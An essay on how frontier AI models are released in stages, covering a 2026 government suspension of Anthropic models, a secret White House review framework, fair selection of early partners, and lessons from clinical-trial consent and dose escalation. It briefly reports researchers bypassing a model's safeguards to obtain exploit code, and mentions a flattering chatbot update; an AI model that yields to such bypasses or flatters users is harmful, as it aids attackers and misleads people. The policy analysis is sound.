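On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later the US government issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users'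 nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and a major backer of Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. However, ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose.

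On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number at around 100. A spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security". The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

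OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on the day of that partial clearance. It had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and at the government's request it limited the launch to about 20 partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

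OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release. Sol had not reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. OpenAI admitted that such tests cannot cover every way of combining a model with other tools, and described Sol as a "step change" in capabilities.

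The preview lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model, and OpenAI began releasing it to the public on 9 July. Quartz reported Altman as saying that the commerce and treasury secretaries and the national cyber director had taken part in the approval, and that federal reviewers had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Without knowing what those concerns were, outsiders cannot judge whether the 13 days made the model safer.

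### The framework that nobody outside may read

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others at the White House that week. They then declined to publish it, and the thresholds, the models covered and the list of trusted partners remained secret, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

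According to Nolan's sources, the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said it does not clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also reportedly limits how a developer's own staff can use a model while the government reviews it. This limit would help with fairness if officials enforce it, because a developer that keeps working with a model during a public delay gives itself a head start.

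Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the briefings. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that 28 groups had asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories, led in part by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts for security, but argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. Customers who want a "government-approved" model have a reason to avoid a developer that has never seen the approval rules.

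The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to the AI critic Gary Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). At the end of September, six companies signed a separate White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) described the pledge as a continuation of self-regulation. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

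### The power of whoever draws up the list

In the early 1960s, a hospital programme in Seattle had one of the first machines that could keep people with kidney failure alive, but far more patients needed treatment than it could take. Doctors decided who was medically suitable, and an anonymous committee of local citizens chose among them. The committee had no fixed criteria, but considered applicants' jobs, families and churchgoing. When a magazine described its methods in 1962, critics pointed out that it favoured people much like its own members. In 1972 Congress largely ended the problem by paying for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. The committee's members seem to have been conscientious people with an awful job, but they had only their own idea of a deserving person to guide them, and rejected patients had no way to challenge it.

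Choosing among companies is less grave than choosing among dying patients, but the people who choose have more to gain. In July the White House took over choosing the partners for Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models, according to a CNBC report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Access is a commercial advantage, and an administration that controls it can use it to reward its friends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that later administrations would use even a well-meant choke point as a tool of political power. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but told PBS News that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a dangerous precedent.

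The government has less legal power than these warnings suggest. The order creates no licensing system, and Just Security argued that the president could not have created one without statutory backing. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had used export controls, which do have the force of law, to take a rival's product off the market. Any company in that position would probably agree. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, therefore calls the framework voluntary in name only.

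Suspected favouritism does damage even if nobody acts on a grudge. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of AI when the government suspended its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or trying to crush a company they disliked. A published test would have settled that question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which makes it even harder for outsiders to trust that the centre's findings are purely technical.

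Less evidence supports the claim that early access discourages criticism. Amazon's researchers reported a flaw in a partner's model, but Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world and supplies much of Anthropic's computing. A start-up whose product depends on next month's model is in a much weaker position. Every customer also lost the use of two models after a finding that Anthropic considered minor, so a partner that finds another bypass might reasonably hesitate to report it.

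Developers have the same problem with the government. Anthropic openly disputed the directive on the day it arrived. In a statement 18 days later, it was much warmer and offered officials early access to models, dedicated staff and computing power. Anthropic may have been satisfied with the outcome, but a company that needs approval for its next release would have written much the same thing even if it were dissatisfied. Its praise of the process is therefore weak evidence that it works.

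### Releasing early and often

Before 2026, the main argument against holding models back was that society needs practice. Altman argued in a February 2023 essay that a gradual succession of releases gives people and institutions time to see what AI can do, adjust the economy and write laws while the stakes are still fairly low. A school that has already dealt with essays written by a weak chatbot is better prepared for a strong one. If a company perfects its model in private for five years, everyone has to adapt at once.

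Hand-picked access does little for this kind of adaptation. OpenAI named none of its partners in the Sol preview, so teachers, courts and small businesses could not learn from what the partners were doing, and reporters could not ask them about it. The developer learns something from a private preview and the partners learn a good deal, but the public gets no practice with the system.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has followed AI companies' safety practices closely, doubted the value of staged release for a different reason. He observed that most new models were only slightly better than models people already had, so releasing them gradually did little to soften the change. He also thought staging would add almost nothing at a company that tested its models well, built strong safeguards and monitored misuse, although he doubted that any company yet did all of this well. He expected staging to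 become more important once a small advance could enable catastrophic misuse.

In cybersecurity, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra met that condition in 2026. For models like these, Stein-Perlman's own reasoning supports staging. It also supports checking how large each advance is, because a strong model is not a large advance in everything. The Amazon technique got Fable 5 to do things that weaker public models could already do, so withdrawing Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people protected very little. OpenAI's preview also held back Terra, a mid-priced model that OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public.

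Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond widely available tools. Developers and governments could apply that criterion to whole models. If a new model is only slightly more capable in dangerous areas than the tools anyone can already use, a private preview reduces little risk and still gives its members an advantage.

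Stein-Perlman also suggested, very tentatively, that companies first release a frontier model without offering fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, software that lets a model carry out long tasks by itself. Companies could limit these functions to trusted users, or to few enough users to monitor closely. This would answer much of the fairness complaint, because everyone would get the model on the same day and companies would choose users only for its most dangerous functions. Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed roughly this pattern.

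### What a short head start can prevent

Supporters of restricted access reply that some harms are permanent. A hospital can restore deleted files from a backup, but it cannot make stolen patient records private again. If attackers and defenders receive a model at the same time, the attackers have the easier job because they need only one unrepaired flaw. Most people who wait a few weeks for access lose some convenience or profit, and preventing even one attack on a power grid would justify that loss.

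A developer that releases a model quickly and broadly is also choosing who will be harmed, if it can foresee who they will be. The victims would mostly be organisations with old software and no security staff. The June order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that may need help improving their defences. Their patients and customers have no more say in the release date than a start-up has in the list of partners, and they stand to lose more.

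This reply is strong, but companies and officials have used it to justify more than it supports. It supports early access for organisations that will spend the time repairing software that other people depend on, but gives no reason to let a bank's trading desk or a consultancy use the model first. The Sol partners were anonymous, so outsiders could not tell how many were doing repairs. The reply also depends on attackers lacking an equally good model. Restrictions on American companies do not bind Chinese developers of open-weight models, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. A head start is worth most in the first weeks, and much less once a comparable model is free to download.

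### Fairer ways to choose

The simplest remedy is to give no customers early access. The James Madison Institute endorsed a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which developers would give CAISI any model with significant new abilities a few weeks before public release. The government could look for threats and coordinate a response, and no company would get ahead of its rivals. This would have worked well for Sol if the delay was for testing. It works less well for a model like Mythos, because defenders who hear about a new kind of attack may still need the model to find their own vulnerabilities.

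Where somebody does have to choose, medicine has a useful standard. In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how a health system can fairly refuse treatments when people disagree about what fairness requires. They proposed that decision-makers publish their decisions and reasons, rely only on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, allow appeals, and have someone enforce these conditions. The White House failed the first condition by keeping the August framework secret, so outsiders can't check whether it met the others.

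Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would be an easy improvement. Officials have good reason to classify the test of a model's hacking abilities, since it might show attackers what to try. That reason does not apply to the criteria, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order does not designate the framework itself as classified. Published criteria can still be unfair. For example, requiring a round-the-clock security team excludes nearly every small organisation, even though the rule sounds neutral.

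Lotteries help when more applicants qualify than a developer can supervise. In 2020 the drug company Novartis offered up to 100 free doses of Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with a severe muscle-wasting disease, in countries that had not yet approved it. It drew names from children whose doctors had applied. Critics objected that the draw ignored how urgently each child needed treatment. That year, hospitals in Pittsburgh gave out a scarce covid-19 drug through a weighted lottery, with better odds for essential workers and people from poor neighbourhoods.

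The objection to the Zolgensma lottery also applies to software defenders, because their needs differ enormously. A company whose code runs in every hospital should not have the same chance of access as one that makes a card game. For ordinary commercial places, however, a lottery is better than favouritism. If 500 qualified companies apply for 20 places, each has a 4% chance, but no official can trade a place for a favour and no winner is indebted to anyone. A lottery also produces better evidence. Winners and losers are alike on average, so a developer can compare them to see what the model changed. It cannot do this with 20 companies it picked for being unusually capable, because they already differed from the rest.

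Reserved places would deal with a different unfairness. The June 2026 directive singled out foreign nationals, and when Mythos 5 came back, it went only to American organisations. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Excluding foreign organisations is shortsighted even from an American point of view, because an American hospital may run software that three volunteers maintain in Portugal. But small and foreign organisations are harder to vet, and every extra place makes a leak more likely. One solution is to give places to intermediaries, such as an open-source foundation or an allied country's cybersecurity agency, which can search for flaws on behalf of hundreds of organisations that could not pass the checks themselves.

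A fixed end date would probably do more than any of these methods, because it limits the damage from a bad choice. If everyone knows that the public will get a model in 30 days, a place on the list gives at most a 30-day advantage, and fewer people will keep quiet for fear of losing it. The June order sets no such date for the partner stage. OpenAI kept its promise of general access in "the coming weeks", but its customers had to trust that it would.

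The risk is that the release date will arrive before the model is safe. Drug regulators would not approve a medicine just because a month had passed. A developer could keep the dangerous functions restricted and release everything else on time. If the whole model needs more time, the developer should say publicly what remains to be done and set a new date. Until then, partners should be allowed to keep using the model to repair software but not for ordinary business, which would give them much less reason to hope for another extension.

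## Can early users give real consent?

Early users must consent, even if a developer or government chooses them fairly. *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (Horng and Grady, 2003) describes four elements of valid consent to research: participants must be competent to decide, receive the relevant information from researchers, understand it, and choose voluntarily. Research codes add that participants may withdraw at any time.

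### Disclosing risks that nobody knows

Disclosure is the hardest part of consent at first exposure. Researchers run a first-in-human trial because they do not know what the drug does to people, so they cannot list its main risks on a consent form. They can describe how the drug affected animals and what similar drugs have done, and say that no person has taken this one. American rules also require researchers, where appropriate, to warn that a treatment may carry unforeseeable risks.

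People can validly accept an unknown risk if they know it is unknown, but not if researchers withhold relevant findings. The consent form in Jesse Gelsinger's trial, for example, left out the monkey deaths. What researchers know also changes during a trial, so the second group of volunteers should hear what happened to the first.

An AI developer has less excuse than a drug company for not knowing the risks to its first users. Before a first human trial, a drug company has tested its drug on a different species, whereas an AI developer has tested the same model that customers will get, and its staff have often used it for weeks. By the time outsiders get access, the developer can usually describe dozens of real failures, but it knows much less about how relying on the model for a year affects a person.

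Withdrawal has limits in both fields. A volunteer can leave a gene therapy trial but cannot have the treatment removed. A chatbot user can stop in seconds, but the developer may already have used their conversations to train the next model.

### Mistaking research for treatment

In 1982 Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz reported on interviews with psychiatric patients who had joined clinical trials. According to *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007), these trials assigned patients to groups at random, gave some a placebo or no treatment, and kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting what. But many patients believed someone had picked their medication because it was best for them. Appelbaum and his colleagues called this the therapeutic misconception.

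Horng and Grady report that some patients in a schizophrenia trial fully understood what random assignment to a placebo meant but did not think it applied to them. They trusted the investigator to give them the best possible care, so they could not imagine being put in the placebo group. A patient can therefore answer questions about the consent form correctly and still have the misconception.

The mistake matters because researchers and doctors make different decisions. A doctor can lower the dose if a drug is making a patient ill, or raise it if the drug isn't working. In a phase I trial, the plan fixes each group's dose, and a patient in an early group may get too little to have any effect.

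Horng and Grady distinguish the misconception from two states of mind that people often confuse with it. They imagine three patients with advanced colon cancer who want to join the same phase I trial. The investigator puts the chance of benefit at 5%.

Horng and Grady distinguish two misunderstandings among trial participants from hope. Mark thinks a cancer drug trial is meant to find out how well the drug will shrink his tumour, which is the therapeutic misconception. Susan knows that the researchers are looking for the highest safe dose, but she puts her own chance of benefit at about 30%, when it is 5%. This is therapeutic misestimation. Thomas understands both the purpose and the odds, and hopes to be one of the 5% who benefit. This is therapeutic optimism, and Horng and Grady see nothing wrong with it.

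They think Mark's mistake is rarely tolerable, because he is agreeing to something different from the real trial. They would make an exception for some late trials that give patients nearly the same care they would get outside. Whether misestimation is tolerable depends on the size of the error and what is at stake for the person. A cellist who expects a 10% chance of hearing loss when the true figure is 90% has not made a meaningful choice. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* gives a similar example of a violinist who risks nerve damage in the fingertips, and adds that the error is worse if a routine treatment would have avoided the danger.

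Horng and Grady suggest that Susan's error might be small enough to leave her consent valid. That seems generous, because she has overestimated the benefit sixfold, and the hope of benefit is the main reason most patients like her join.

Experts have not fully agreed on what patients ought to believe. In 2005 Henderson and colleagues held a workshop where leading researchers on the subject discussed a draft survey question about the purpose of a study. Everyone agreed that "only to help patients enrolled in the study" was wrong, but some thought the right answer was to help only future patients, and others thought it was to help both. They settled on a narrower definition, under which a person has the misconception if they do not understand that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalisable knowledge, whether or not they might also benefit. This definition does not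 cover misjudging the odds. It also applies to researchers, with good reason, since 20% of American oncologists in one survey saw the main purpose of research as ensuring state-of-the-art therapy for the participants.

### How many patients misunderstand

Estimates of how common the misconception is vary widely with the question asked. An American research team had classed 68% of one group of cancer patients as having it. The team later asked 98 similar patients in phase I trials whether the trial was mostly intended to help research or to help them, and this time also asked what they thought the question meant. Some thought it was about their own reasons for joining, so an answer of "to help me" did not show that they misunderstood the trial. Only 12% definitely had the misconception. Another 24.5% were too unclear about the questions to classify, but even if all of them had it, the rate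 would be about 37%.

Expectations of benefit are just as sensitive to wording. Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2012), in *Research participants' high expectations of benefit in early-phase oncology trials*, randomly assigned 171 patients in phase I or II cancer trials to different questions. Patients asked how confident they were that the treatment would help them answered 64 out of 100 on average. Those asked how many patients out of 100 would benefit answered 43 on average. The first question prompts people to express hope, so a high answer may come from someone like Thomas. But 43 is far too high for a typical phase I trial. Patients who knew less about research also tended to give higher answers to both questions.

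Talking to a doctor may not correct patients' overestimates of their chance of benefit. *A study of motivations and expectations of patients* surveyed 396 people considering their first phase I cancer trial at one centre. Before the consultation, about 43% thought their tumour would shrink, and afterwards about 47% did. Only 301 people answered the second questionnaire, so the small rise may mean little, but there was no large fall. Even in recent phase I cancer trials, fewer than one patient in five has had a substantial response. Among the patients surveyed, 84% ranked possible tumour shrinkage as their most important motive, and 38% cited benefit to others.

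Patients also misunderstand other parts of the form. *Challenges in informed consent decision-making in Korean clinical research* cites a meta-analysis by Tam and colleagues, covering 30 years, in which the share of participants who understood a given item of consent ranged from 52% to 76%. They best understood their freedom to withdraw and least understood random assignment and placebos, which had also confused the patients of 1982. About a third of participants did not understand the risks and side effects.

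Better explanations help. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) tested an explanation of the scientific reasons for a trial's design, such as why researchers assign people at random. Patients who heard it showed less therapeutic misconception than those who got an ordinary consent procedure, and were not significantly less willing to join. The trials were hypothetical, though, and it is easier to think clearly about a trial when your own treatment does not depend on it.

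### Payment and repeat volunteers

Healthy volunteers have no disease for the drug to treat, so the main worry about their consent is money. It is more useful to worry that a large payment will make people ignore risks or lie about their health than that it will persuade them to join. Research rules forbid "undue influence", which is often read to mean that payment must not lead people to join a trial they would otherwise have refused. Taken literally, this would forbid most payments, because few people would spend two weeks in a clinic having their blood drawn unpaid.

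The opposite worry is that low pay exploits people. If an ethics committee has decided that a trial's risk is acceptable, cutting the payment from $3,000 to $1,000 leaves the volunteer with less money without making the drug any safer. Bobier (2024), in *Risky first-in-human clinical trials on medically fragile persons*, similarly argues that because patients often get a bad deal from a risky first trial, researchers should pay them fairly. For Bobier, the payment acknowledges the moral cost and doesn't improve the balance of medical risk and benefit.

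American trials typically pay volunteers $100 to $300 a day, according to Fisher and Walker. Some volunteers dismiss undue inducement as a fiction that suits companies because it keeps pay down. Yet some of the same people admit to joining trials they considered too risky because the money was too good to refuse. Fisher and Walker describe the poverty and discrimination behind such choices as possible "structural coercion". These volunteers have few other ways to earn a living, which can pressure them into joining a trial without anyone threatening them.

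Volunteers are not always so poor, and few say that money is their only reason. Rein-Hedin, Schultzberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 135 people who had taken part in trials in Sweden (*Characteristics, Motivations, and Preferences of Healthy Volunteers in Phase I Clinical Trials*). The amount of pay was fairly or very important to 94%, and contributing to medical research to 87%. Competent staff mattered to 99%. Most had low incomes, but a third were students, and neither migrants nor unemployed people were overrepresented. Only 3% had worried much about side effects. These results are probably a little too positive, because the company that ran the trials also ran the survey and could not reach people who had dropped out and not come back.

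Some people enrol in trial after trial. In the United States, this can bring in more than $30,000 a year, according to Bompart (2019) in *Healthy Volunteers for Clinical Trials in Resource-Poor Settings*. He describes a sample of 100 people who had joined at least two studies in the previous year. Three-quarters had at some time hidden health information, such as an illness, another medicine or a trial they were still in, to avoid being turned away. At one phase I unit in London, about one in ten volunteers screened between 1997 and 2001 had finished another trial in the past 12 weeks, despite signing a statement that they had not.

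Consent rules assume that the researcher knows more than the participant, but a volunteer who secretly joins two trials at once is withholding information from the researchers. The two experimental drugs may interact in the volunteer's body. They may also distort the results, so that a later patient takes a dose that looked safer than it was. France requires researchers to enter healthy volunteers in a national registry and caps their earnings at €4,500 a year. Britain's registry tracks when volunteers last took a study drug but not what they earned, so it prevents overlapping trials without limiting how much a poor person may earn from trials.

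Many volunteers also decide to take part before anyone gives them information about the trial. Bompart cites an Indian study in which most had done this, and an Israeli study in which 58% had not tried to work out the risks and benefits. People often click "I agree" in the same way when they install an app.

### Customers who pay to go first

Early users of AI are rarely paid, and many are charged for access. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser by itself, as a "research preview" for American subscribers who paid $200 a month. A company that charges for early access is not using money to persuade people to take a risk.

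Charging for access causes a different problem, because customers reasonably assume that a product on sale is finished. A customer who thinks the developer has finished testing makes a mistake much like Mark's. Someone who knows the model is experimental but expects it to fail once a month, when it fails every day, is closer to Susan. Labels such as "beta" and "preview" do little to correct either mistake, because software companies have overused them. Google kept the beta label on Gmail for five years, and by then tens of millions of people relied on it.

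It is unclear how many early users of AI make these mistakes, and the cancer studies suggest that the answer would depend heavily on how researchers asked. Researchers should ask customers what they think the company is still trying to find out, not just whether they know that a product is in preview. They should then check how customers understood the question.

Most published work on therapeutic misconception and AI concerns chatbots that people use for emotional support. In *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) imagine Jane, who lives far from her therapist and has lost her job. Her therapist offers her a $10-a-month chatbot to track her mood between sessions. Jane comes to treat it as a replacement for therapy, and it disappoints her when she becomes suicidal. The paper describes four ways this misunderstanding can arise: misleading marketing,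 the bond users form with the chatbot, biased design that leads to bad advice, and the chatbot's failure to help users make their own decisions.

Their best evidence comes from the marketing of Woebot, a chatbot. The company behind it stated on its website that the product should not replace clinical care and that the FDA had not evaluated it. On the same website, the company offered "easy-to-use therapeutic solutions" and pointed out that traditional care is not always available when people need it. A user could easily dismiss the disclaimer as a legal formality and believe the rest.

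Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon use the term more loosely, however. Jane overestimated what a product could do, which is closer to Susan's error. She did not mistake research for treatment, because nobody was doing research on her. *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists* applies the term just as loosely to students who thought that AI could offer therapy like a human professional's. The idea has not spread far, since only two articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mention it.

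The original meaning fits developers' more ordinary practice of comparing two versions of a model by assigning users to them at random, as OpenAI did before it released the flattering GPT-4o update. A lonely person who gets the new version may believe the chatbot has become warmer because it knows them better. The patients of 1982 made the same mistake when they thought a doctor had chosen their pills.

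### What early users are told

American rules set out what a consent form for a phase I trial must contain. The terms customers accept to try an unfinished AI service are much shorter. OpenAI's *Service Terms* cover anything it offers on an "alpha, preview, early access, or beta basis". Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* have a similar clause for services in "pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial form". OpenAI also wrote separate *Early Access Terms* (2024) for safety researchers who wanted to test models before release.

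ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, part of an archive of companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's *Business Terms* of January 2026, in which the company accepts no liability for beta services and tells customers to use them at their own risk. ConductAtlas also summarises how Anthropic may use the conversations of people with personal accounts.

| | Phase I consent form (US) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
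| Purpose | States that the study is research and explains its aims | "Testing and evaluation"; for safety researchers, safety research only | A service in trial form |
| Known risks | Describes all reasonably foreseeable risks | General warning: the service comes "as-is" | General warning: it may not suit production use, and comes "as-is" |
| Data use | Explains how far researchers will keep records confidential | May review safety researchers' prompts and the model's answers to enforce its terms | May train on personal users' conversations unless they opt out; may still use feedback and conversations flagged for safety |
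| Withdrawal | Participant may leave at any time without penalty | Company may change, interrupt or cancel safety researchers' access | Company offers the service on a temporary basis |
| Injury | States whether treatment or compensation is available | No liability for beta services, and no indemnity | "As-is", so no promise of quality |

The biggest difference between a consent form and the beta clauses is whom they protect. A consent form sets out what participants may do and what researchers owe them, while the beta clauses mostly list the company's rights and the obligations it disclaims. For example, OpenAI excludes its preview services from any indemnity (a promise to cover a customer's costs if somebody else sues), so customers have less protection when they use the version most likely to go wrong. ConductAtlas found that clause still in force in October 2026.

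An ethics committee would probably reject OpenAI's liability clause, because American research rules do not let a consent form release researchers from liability for negligence, or even appear to. The same rules require researchers to say whether injured participants will get compensation, but do not require them to provide it. The European Union goes further and requires its member states to have systems for compensating people injured in a trial.

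Judging a contract as if it were a consent form is a little unfair, because developers publish their known risks elsewhere. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's failures more frankly than many consent forms describe a drug's. But it runs to more than 200 pages, and users don't have to read any of it before using the model. Medicine has the same problem with long consent forms. Since 2019, federally funded researchers in the United States have had to begin these forms with a short summary of the points most likely to affect a person's decision. A developer could easily show a similar summary on the screen where users turn on a preview.

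The terms for safety researchers come closest to a research agreement, because they state a purpose and people have to apply. But those researchers are investigators studying the model, while customers who use a preview for their ordinary work are much more like trial participants.

Trusted partner organisations can probably give valid consent, because they can negotiate their own contracts and have lawyers to read them. But an employee who has to use the model has not signed anything, and may find it hard to refuse for the same reasons as a developer's own staff.

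### When research law applies

American research law rarely covers staged releases, though many of them look like research. The main federal regulation, the Common Rule, applies to studies that a participating federal agency conducts or pays for. The FDA has similar rules for clinical tests of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. Neither set of rules applies when a company uses its own money to test a general chatbot on its customers. If the company claims that the chatbot treats depression, the FDA may regard it as a medical device, and the company may then need an ethics committee's approval to test it on patients.

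Even federally funded work may fall outside the Common Rule, because the rule defines research and human subjects narrowly. Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech explained these definitions at a workshop that the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) described in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). As in the Belmont Report, research must aim at generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information, through interaction or from identifiable private records. A company that only wants to know whether its new model works well enough to sell can argue that it is evaluating a product. If it studies the model's errors, it can argue that the study is about the model, not about any person.

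Jenkins concluded that many AI projects will not readily fit the definition of human subjects research, and that many of those that do will be exempt from full review. Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind told the same workshop that ethics committees review surprisingly few of the AI studies that involve participants. An ethics committee did review the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI study of 981 ChatGPT users. OpenAI probably would not have needed that review if it had followed the same people for the same four weeks on its own to improve its product.

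This gap became famous in June 2014, when researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published a study of 689,003 Facebook users in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some posts with positive words from one group's news feeds and some posts with negative words from another's. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own, a drop of about 0.1 percentage points. Many users were furious about the experiment.

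The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. By any of the standards above, they had not, because nobody had told them about the experiment or offered them a way out. Facebook did not add the word "research" to the policy's list of uses until four months after the experiment. Cornell's ethics committee had decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. In a later expression of concern, the journal acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but said that the study might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

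The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended the experiment in part. She pointed out that Facebook changes its news feed all the time without knowing how the changes affect people, and that users object only when the company tries to find out. If the law required consent for experiments but not for untested changes, companies would have a reason to stop measuring harm, or to measure it and publish nothing. This is a good argument against copying the Common Rule's definition into AI law. A developer that gives a new model to a million people and studies the effects should not face stricter rules than one that does the same without studying them.

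Facebook could not easily have warned users that it was about to hide cheerful posts without spoiling the result of its experiment. A developer previewing a new model doesn't have this reason to avoid asking for consent, since it usually wants everyone to know that the model is new.

### A test for early-access programmes

A developer should therefore have a duty to get consent whenever it exposes people to a system it is still testing, whether or not it calls this research. An early-access programme passes if the answer to all of these questions is yes.

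1. Before users got access, did the developer tell them on a single page that the system is still under test, what it hopes to learn from their use, and the worst failures it has seen so far?
2. When the developer asked a sample of users to explain those points in their own words, did at least three-quarters get each one right? That is roughly what medical trials achieve on their best-understood items.
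3. Could people say no and keep the existing model at the same price?
4. Can users leave whenever they like, get a refund for the time they have not used, and keep their conversations out of training?
5. Has the developer promised to tell users promptly about serious new risks, and accepted liability for harm caused by its own negligence?

OpenAI's current beta terms fail on liability. A developer can easily keep conversations out of training if it decides to before the preview starts, but doing so afterwards is close to impossible because nobody can reliably remove one person's words from a model already trained on them.

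## Raising exposure step by step

Consent lets people accept a risk but does not reduce it. Drug researchers reduce the risk by starting with a very small dose and increasing it slowly. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, describes how to do this in its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which took effect in February 2018. AI developers also increase exposure in steps, but they have no agreed way to measure a person's exposure.

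### Choosing the first dose

Researchers can calculate a first dose from the highest dose that did animals no harm, known as the no observed adverse effect level. They convert it to a human equivalent and divide that by a safety factor. Suppose the highest harmless dose in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Under American guidance from 2005, researchers divide by 6.2 to adjust for body size, which gives about 8 milligrams per kilogram. They then divide by a standard safety factor of 10, so a volunteer who weighs 60 kilograms would get about 48 milligrams. The European agency prefers to compare the exposures that doses produce in the body, because a rat and a person may absorb the same drug differently.

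Another way is to begin with the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, the minimal anticipated biological effect level. Researchers estimate it from animal studies and from tests on human cells, which show how much of its target the drug occupies at each concentration. This method is safer for drugs designed to act on a human target, because an animal without that target may tolerate a very large dose. One such drug, the antibody TGN1412, seemed safe in monkeys but put six volunteers in intensive care in 2006.

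The agency lets the developer choose between these methods but requires a written justification. It generally wants healthy volunteers to start below the dose at which the drug is expected to begin working. Researchers should use a larger safety factor if the drug is of a new kind, its effects are irreversible, animal tests are poor predictors of its effects in people, or a small increase in dose could cause a large increase in effect. Patients may start higher, particularly those with advanced cancer, for whom a dose too low to have any effect may be inappropriate.

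### From one volunteer to the next group

Researchers give the drug to small groups, often of about eight people, some of whom get a placebo. In a practice called sentinel dosing, one person in each group takes the drug before the others, sometimes alongside one person who takes the placebo. Staff watch these volunteers for a period that depends on how quickly the drug acts, how long it stays in the body, and how uncertain the researchers are about it. They review the results before anyone else in the group gets a dose, and review the whole group's results before the next group gets a higher dose.

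The trial plan must state in advance the largest permitted increase between groups, the maximum number of groups, and a ceiling on exposure. Researchers should take smaller steps if they might not notice an adverse effect before it became irreversible. The plan may allow a longer review when something unexpected turns up, but shortening a review requires a formal amendment, which in the EU needs outside approval. Some harms appear late, so if researchers decide on the next dose after 48 hours and a volunteer falls ill on day seven, they must take the illness into account at the next decision.

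Repeated doses bring a further risk, because a drug can build up in the body. If half of each dose is still there a day later, a person who takes one pill a day will eventually have about twice as much in their body as after the first pill. The agency therefore wants researchers to first test single doses that produce at least as much exposure as they expect from repeated doses.

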